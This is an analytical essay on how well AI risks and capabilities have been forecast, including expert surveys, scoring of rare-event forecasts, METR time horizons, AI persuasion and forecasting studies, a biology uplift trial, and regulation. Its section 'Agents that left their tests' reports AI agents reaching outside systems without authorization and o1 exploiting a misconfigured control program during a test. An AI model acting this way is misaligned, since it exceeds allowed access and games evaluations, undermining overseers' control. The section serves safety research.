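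The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is more recent, but its question was about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Extinction is a narrower outcome, so these estimates cannot be used to tell whether experts have become more worried about it since 2022.

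Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that many estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging their answers would not remove a bias that most of them share. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the low response rate as a weakness of AI Impacts' large survey of AI researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey's framing of its questions. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned different wordings to respondents in 2023, and that the median was 5% or 10% for all three wordings. This is some evidence that the answers did not depend on one loaded phrase, but it does not show that researchers know the true probability.

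### Telling a good forecaster from a cautious one

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a record of accurate forecasts would not reveal whether someone greatly overestimates rare dangers. If they are right, governments could not resolve such large differences between estimates by trusting the forecasters with the best records.

Suppose that F and G each forecast a large number of events, and that the true probabilities of these events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G also knows it but never goes below 1%, so if an event has a one-in-a-million chance, G still reports 1%. F is the better forecaster, but we have to find this out from their scores. Two common ways of scoring a forecast are:

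- The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A higher score is better.
- The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions. The two forecasters would behave differently on only one question in a hundred, and F's average advantage on those questions is tiny. Luck causes far larger differences in their scores, because each score depends on whether an uncertain event happens. Ignoring constant factors, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make roughly a hundred million (10⁸) forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion (10¹²) with the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. They conclude that such overestimation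 is "simply empirically undetectable".

Most of the difficulty disappears if F and G answer the same questions. Whenever the true probability is at least 1%, they give the same forecast and receive the same score, so luck on those questions cancels out. With ε = 0.01 for G's lowest forecast and *p* for the true probability, F's average advantage per question under the logarithmic score is

∫₀^ε [*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε))] d*p* ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025.

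The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. F has a 95% chance of coming out ahead when the average advantage equals 1.645 standard errors, which requires

*N* ≈ 1.645² × variance / (average advantage)² ≈ 2.7 / 0.000025 ≈ 108,000 questions.

Under the Brier score, the average advantage is about ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so the same formula gives about 81,000. If the true probability is below 1% for every question, F and G disagree on all of them, and both numbers fall by a factor of 100, to about 1,080 and 810. All these figures are approximate, and the last two are especially rough because only around five in a thousand such events would happen.

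No tournament asks 100,000 questions, but one could ask a thousand about rare events, and large errors would show up with even fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and the true chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% had been correct, the chance of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so the forecaster would already look too pessimistic.

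Overestimation of rare events is therefore detectable in principle. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites studies in which people tended to make this error. The tournament's organizers write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but greatly overestimate it when asked to think about it. However, in an article from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman reports that precise numbers improved forecasters' accuracy most when they were describing very small probabilities.

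Even a thousand well-chosen questions would not fully test a forecaster's judgment about AI, because they would have to be about ordinary rare events, such as coups, floods or bank failures. Someone who judges these well might still judge AI badly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a brilliant election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe this, because skill at forecasting elections has nothing to do with aliens.

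The 2022 tournament allows a limited test of whether accuracy on other questions helps to identify the right view of AI. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so a government could not have used it to decide whether to believe the worried participants or the unworried ones.

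### Probabilities for events that happen once

Defenders of forecasting answer that governments often have to judge events that have no close precedent. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes four tournaments that the research agency of the US intelligence services funded between 2011 and 2015 to learn how to predict unique events. One question was who would become president of Russia in 2012. Although each event happened only once, the organizers could score the forecasts and see which methods worked.

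Forecasts can also help by changing as news arrives. On Metaculus, the combined forecast of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January 2022. It reached 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began 13 days later. Newspapers in those weeks ran confident articles on both sides.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that unique events can have probabilities, but they object to using these particular probabilities to justify public policy, because the forecasters have so little evidence. They also doubt that numbers communicate the danger better than words do. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

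They support forecasts of AI's measurable effects, such as its impact on jobs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which Narayanan wrote with Murphy, Rosenberg and others, introduces a panel of 339 experts who regularly make testable forecasts. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Anyone can check this forecast in a few years and see whether the same experts continue to do well, which is not possible with a forecast of extinction.

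### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "speculative risk" to separate dangers that research might rule out from dangers that will remain uncertain. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk because better measurements could show whether it would hit the Earth in 2032. Nuclear war is not one, because it mostly depends on decisions that leaders have not yet made.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In this scenario, an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against people's intentions. They group it with the risk of the asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth, because in both cases further research could show that the true risk is zero. The danger from misalignment depends on assumptions about how developers will build AI systems and how organizations will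 use them, and if those assumptions are false, there might be no risk.

The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction is incoherent. Someone with perfect knowledge of the future would give nuclear war a probability of either 0% or 100%, just as they would for the asteroid. Ordinary forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. The middle half of Metaculus estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. The historical rate is one nuclear conflict in about 80 years, but no sensible forecaster would rely on that rate alone, since it would stay the same even if a leader announced an attack.

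The group also points out that learning whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon would affect the estimated risk of nuclear war, just as learning whether future AI systems will pursue their own goals would affect the estimated risk from AI. It accepts that the risk from AI is harder to estimate but calls this a difference of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor said much the same about reference classes in 2024, so the two sides are fairly close on this point.

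The distinction can still help governments decide how to spend money. Research that might show a danger does not exist could be very valuable. But the fact that a risk is speculative is no reason to think it is small. Astronomers responded to YR4 by measuring it again, and they could expect an answer well before 2032. AI researchers cannot be sure they will understand misalignment before someone builds a system that could cause a disaster.

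*'Dissolving' AI Risk* uses uncertainty to argue for a lower estimate of the risk, without dismissing the danger. It starts from a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which several conditions must all hold for AI to disempower humanity. For instance, people would have to build systems capable of this, and find safe systems harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive. Multiplying the average answers for each condition from the essay's survey of 42 people gives a risk of 18.7%. Accounting for the uncertainty in each condition lowers the essay's best estimate to about 1.6%, and it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

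Suppose, for example, that a disaster requires two things to go wrong, and for each we think the true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% risk of disaster. But the four equally likely combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk is below 10% in three of the four, even though the average is 25%.

The result depends on every step being necessary, but there may be other routes to disaster. It also leaves a smaller chance that we live in a world where the risk is very high, which still matters a great deal to a government that cares about the average number of deaths. The paper's author would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried a 1.6% chance of death. The paper recommends spending much more on finding out whether we are in a high-risk or a low-risk world,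 which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want from research on speculative risks.

### What COVID-19 can show

Even if the distinction is sound, the AI Futures Project thinks that giving speculative risks a lower priority is a dangerous mistake. Its main example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups who thought differently about the virus. One group saw that cases were growing exponentially in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other group, whom he called "base-raters", knew that the world rarely changes quickly. They distrusted mathematical arguments and thought very bad outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen did not know which group was right, though he leaned towards the worried one.

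Before COVID-19 became a pandemic, the case for worry rested on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. The AI Futures Project recalls people saying for this reason that there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic. It argues that governments should have acted on their best understanding, because by the time they were certain it might have been too late. It also argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger too often act as if they were sure they were safe.

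The comparison is weaker as evidence about AI itself. There had been many pandemics before COVID-19, and scientists could already count the people who had caught the virus. There is no comparable count of AI systems that have permanently escaped human control. The group anticipates the objection that it chose a warning that came true and ignored false alarms such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. It answers that it is only asking governments to combine expert judgment, common sense and cost-benefit analysis. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much a government should give up when experts disagree by a factor of 100.

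In March 2020, governments could respond to COVID-19 with cheap measures, such as buying masks, or very disruptive ones, such as closing schools. An unproven danger could justify buying masks well before it justified closing schools. Similarly, an unproven danger from AI could justify funding research well before it justified banning large models, because a ban would be much more disruptive.

### Who has to prove what

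The harm done by restrictions is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In the 2024 essay they write that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download has to explain to the people harmed by the ban why the danger is real, whereas someone giving odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation. The government can only pass on the explanation the forecasters gave it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecasters do not have a good one.

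They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI development. This is also why they examine reasons the estimates may be too high and set aside reasons they may be too low. In 2025 they added that many opponents of California's AI safety bill, apart from the companies with money at stake, had felt the government was exceeding its authority.

The AI Futures Project asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor apply this standard evenly. They want policy to address risks such as discrimination and the erosion of social trust, but nobody has a precise model of how AI affects trust, and beliefs about discrimination are often controversial. A strict version of the standard would prevent governments from acting on most of the problems that Narayanan and Kapoor care about. A milder version, in which a policy needs stronger evidence the more it restricts people, is easier to defend.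 It would require very strong evidence for a worldwide ban on superintelligence and much less for a duty to report accidents.

Uncertainty also makes it harder to be confident that restrictions are a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay asked how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their reasons include the danger of relying on a few companies whose models could share the same weakness. But these reasons are also judgments about an unprecedented situation, and they lack a reference class just as the forecasts Narayanan and Kapoor criticize do.

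According to another comment, both sides face the problem that a single probability of doom does not show how much a policy would change the risk, which is what a government needs to know. For an asteroid, we can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such clear baseline, because if nobody does anything, there is no AI and no risk. Companies also work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so it is hard even to imagine AI development without any safety work.

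### Policies for a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can plan without first agreeing on how likely the risk is, so their position differs from the view that AGI is too uncertain to plan for. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are worth having even if the risk turns out to be negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. Decision theorists have developed formal rules for making choices without an agreed probability.

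In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call some of these policies "no regret", including funding research on AI risks, requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be open about them, protecting whistleblowers, collecting reports of harm and building early warning systems. The AI Futures Project supports several of the same measures and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies".

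They disagree about policies that would help in one future and cause harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend that governments encourage competition and open releases of AI models. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so it does not meet their own standard of helping whatever happens. The first reader suggested a stricter test, that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Transparency rules and whistleblower protections would probably pass, but open releases might not, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

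## How well general systems have been forecast so far

People can now compare many forecasts about general-purpose models with what happened. Forecasters' accuracy depended on whether they were predicting a model's capabilities, its behavior or the harm people would do with it.

### Smooth losses and sudden skills

Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. The training loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gave the correct word a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −log *p*, and the training loss is the average over a very large amount of text. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that it was roughly proportional to

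*C*^(−0.05),

where *C* is the amount of computation in training. Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

However, nobody can tell from a model's loss which skills it has. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) illustrates this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Sums make up a tiny part of the text a model learns from, so even a large improvement in arithmetic hardly changes the average loss.

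Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities appear this way, a developer could test a series of small models, find nothing wrong and then build a large one that is dangerous.

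Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. The model's skill at each step may therefore have improved gradually even though its test score rose sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models in the GPT-3 family partial credit for sums that were nearly right, the improvement with model size looked smooth.

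This explains the jumps but does not always make them easier to predict. A bank needs every part of a transfer to be correct, so it cares about the harsh score. To predict that score, a forecaster has to know the task's steps and measure smaller models' success at each one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier attempts to predict performance on particular tasks and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

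### What forecasters expected in 2022

Most forecasters don't start from training loss. They look at recent results and use their judgment. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, best known for its estimates of extinction, also asked how well AI would do on several tests over the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the answers. The participants had given these probabilities to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

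| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' figures for the four outcomes gives about one in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four only if they were independent. They were not, because one mistaken belief about the pace of AI would make all four forecasts too low. For the same reason, asking a forecaster more questions about AI will not average out such a mistake.

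The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

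Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal but still did not beat the trend rule. This makes it hard to argue that expert judgment adds much over a few years, but it does not prove that extending a trend is the best way to predict AI. The comparison covers all 38 questions with known outcomes, and many of them concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

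*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that members of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel expected AI to have a greater impact in spring 2026 than they had nine months earlier. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Another of the institute's 2026 reports concluded from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

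The panel's results also need careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after readers criticized an error involving the framing of a survey question, as a note to its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges.

### Longer tasks and too few of them to measure

Scores on tests such as MMLU stop being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. METR, an American organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid this problem by measuring the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones. The model's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate on the fitted curve is 50%.

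In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (later in 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

These horizons became popular with forecasters because they grew regularly, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have predicted a horizon of about 3.6 hours by March 2026. That month, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. For models since 2024, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days. At that rate, the same extrapolation would have given about 22 hours. A forecaster in early 2025 would have been right to expect continued exponential growth, but would have needed to guess that the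 rate had changed.

METR's tasks then became too easy. To estimate a horizon accurately, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and it had too few that were long enough. The curve therefore crosses 50% where there is little data, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can write longer tasks, but a skilled person then has to spend days or weeks on each one to measure how long it takes.

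Even an accurate 50% horizon would not be enough to tell an employer when to rely on a model. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested treating an agent as if it had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

0.5^(*t*/*h*).

With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, such an agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real agents do not follow this formula exactly, since they can correct their mistakes or compound them. But the formula shows how one model can support both the AI Futures Project's claims about rapid progress and Narayanan's complaint about reliability.

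### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario, published in April 2025, contains enough dated predictions to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group judged that measurable progress during 2025 had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of the events it described were on schedule. At that pace, a development predicted to take two years would take about three. The group was grading its own work, and the 65% figure is imprecise because it combines several different measures. Still, the scenario's predictions were too early, whereas those of most participants in the 2022 tournament were too late.

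*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that in 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, three researchers from the group that wrote the scenario, moved their estimates of AGI's arrival to later dates, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still.

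Changing a forecast as evidence arrives is good practice, but forecasts that depend on METR's measurements become harder to check when METR can no longer measure the best models accurately. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computation would be required for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give it up.

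### Forecasting world events

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that machines surpass people at chess because people calculate slowly, but that in forecasting and persuasion much of the error is unavoidable and people already perform close to the limit.

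The AI Futures Project doubts that people are so close to the limit, because forecasting methods have kept improving. It argues that someone looking for the best possible forecaster would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980 and to individual superforecasters in 2010, and that better methods later beat both.

AI has caught up quickly since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* notes that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen, who was much closer, expected one or two. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on the institute's benchmark of real-world questions, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute found that AI agents had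 probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) in the newsletter Telling the Future. The newsletter's author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. A man in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing.

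The cup matches Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction only loosely. Some of its questions were about the price of crude oil or an outbreak of hantavirus rather than geopolitics. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months. Entrants earned points by staying closest to the right answer for longest, which probably helps a program that can check the news at any hour.

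Rankings in such contests can also be misleading. In the spring 2026 cup, a bot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%, but it also came 33rd among the 54 people who took part most fully, which puts it in the bottom half of that group.

The institute's benchmark is a closer test because it compares AI with superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect parity if people are near the limit, but the AI Futures Project would expect it too, because a system must match people before it surpasses them. The next few years should help show whether AI goes beyond parity. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

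Even then, people could disagree about the human side of the comparison. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that people and AI should work together. Many top forecasters already use AI for research. If an AI assistant counts as a "simple automated tool", a human team could always include the best machine, and the prediction would be very hard to refute. If it doesn't, the prediction compares AI with a way of working that skilled forecasters are abandoning.

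Governments also need conditional forecasts, such as how a vaccine mandate would change the number of deaths. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes these from ordinary forecasts, such as who will win an election. About a year before that article, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts consulted for the article thought AI was still worse at them than the best superforecasters. An AI system that predicts elections as well as anyone may therefore still give poor advice on which policy to choose.

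### Persuasion

A larger experiment bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand. The best could win up to £1,000.

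The debaters raised people's agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. The AI raised it by a further 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually in the first two studies scored above the AI.

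The AI had a large advantage in the speed and length of its replies. The debaters took 95 seconds to write about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were largely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

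None of this tests the prediction directly, because people can change a rating without giving anything up. The fourth study came closer by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already considered an experiment in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often donate voluntarily, so this would not show whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The objection is even stronger when the amount is £1. Their prediction about self-interest therefore still stands, largely because nobody has tested it when people had much to lose, and such an experiment would be hard to design ethically.

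Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction has held up less well. They thought that people were close to the limit in persuasion and that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks outside games like chess. In these conversations people were well short of the limit, apparently because they were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor said it was unclear how much to allow for minor human limitations. They could argue that the tie between AI and people at human speed supports them, but a political campaign has no reason to slow its AI down.

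The effects were also mostly temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not detect. AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who exchanged text with strangers, so the result may not apply to speech or to advice from a trusted friend. Someone who saw only the first results might have predicted much more lasting influence than one conversation produced.

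### Agents that left their tests

In 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside systems without authorization. Researchers had described this kind of conduct by 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, discussed systems that exploit flaws in how people score them, or cause damage while pursuing a goal because nobody told them to avoid it.

OpenAI had reported a small example in September 2024. During a hacking exercise for its o1 model, the program that o1 was supposed to attack failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control program that OpenAI had misconfigured, and used it to get the answer. It stayed on OpenAI's test machines but went outside the exercise the testers had designed.

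Researchers had foreseen this kind of behavior, but a warning that some agent will one day leave its test environment has no deadline, so it can never be proven false. To plan a test, a laboratory needs to know how often its agents will try to get out and whether its barriers will hold. Since agents did get out, the laboratories must have misjudged at least one of these.

The frequency of a behavior is easier to forecast. Suppose an agent tries something forbidden in one run out of 10,000. Testers who watch 1,000 runs have only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but it is almost certain to happen at least once in 100,000 runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, describes a way to use the worst responses in a small test to estimate how often rare behavior will appear later. The researchers found that their forecasts could work for up to a thousand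 times as many queries as they had tested.

The method assumes that later queries resemble earlier ones and that developers have not changed the model. An agent that finds a new password or starts working with other agents is in a situation the test did not cover. The rate can also change with the next model, just as an arithmetic score can.

The early warnings were most useful for designing barriers. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "least privilege", the computer security rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires. Engineers can follow this rule without predicting what an agent will try, though they can still misapply it.

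### The biology trial

A model that can pass a difficult biology exam may not make its user any better at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with practical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human help on tasks that together simulate how scientists produce a virus. All of them had access to the internet, and 77, chosen at random, also had access to leading language models. The models ran without the filters that companies normally use to block dangerous biological requests.

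The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Models often gave wrong answers to the more specialized questions, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The ratio of the two success rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. If access to a model had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Some results suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and people with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps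 tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also left out some of what a real attacker would have to do, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. But a determined attacker might be better at getting help from a model than people with four hours of training. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate for later ones.

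Before the results came out, 77 forecasters had predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for the share of people who would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
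| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected models to help much more than they did. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the largest errors, perhaps because they underestimated how hard it is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 of them. Active Site, which ran the trial, also notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that many experts had expected a larger effect.

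Taken with the 2022 tournament, this suggests that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written tests, then overestimated how much a high-scoring model would help an inexperienced person. Raising every estimate of AI's effects to correct the first error would have made the second one worse.

The trial changed opinions about the wider danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. The route from laboratory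 skill to an epidemic includes many steps that the trial did not measure.

### How far ahead the forecasts held

Training loss is the most predictable of these quantities, and developers can estimate it before a large training run. Forecasters who extended trends in overall capability got the direction right about a year ahead, but they were much less reliable about speed. METR's older trend was too slow by a factor of at least four after 13 months, while *AI 2027* was too fast within its first year. Over three years, skilled forecasters gave low probabilities to most of the test results that AI achieved. Nobody has a dependable method for predicting when a particular skill will appear.

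Over a decade, it has been possible to predict which kinds of behaviour AI systems would show. How often a behaviour occurs has been predictable only over short periods, for the same model in similar conditions. There are too few outcomes to judge anyone's record of forecasting harm. One trial with models from 2025 cannot show whether forecasters will overestimate how much the next models help beginners, but repeating the trial could. The forecasters expected 7% of people with access to models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

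Most forecasts of AI's wider effects are not yet due. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. Some are about employment and the software industry's share of the American economy, and one is about whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

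## What happened when rules for specific uses met general-purpose models

Most early rules on AI assumed that a developer could say what a system was for before anyone used it. That is possible for a sepsis alert but not for a chatbot, so regulators in the United States and Europe have had to extend their old rules to cover general-purpose models or write new ones. Their attempts are direct evidence of how much policy for narrow systems also works for general-purpose models.

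A law can regulate how AI is used, the models themselves or the companies that develop them. Use-based regulation covers what people do with a system, such as choosing whom to hire. Model-based regulation covers a model, usually once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. Entity-based regulation covers companies that meet certain criteria, such as spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI research.

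### Intended use

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A flat wooden stick is a device if a company sells it as a tongue depressor, but not if it is sold for ice lollies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers the maker's intent from labels, advertising and the product's design. Once the agency knows the intended use, it knows which patients belong in a trial, which errors to count and what the label should warn about.

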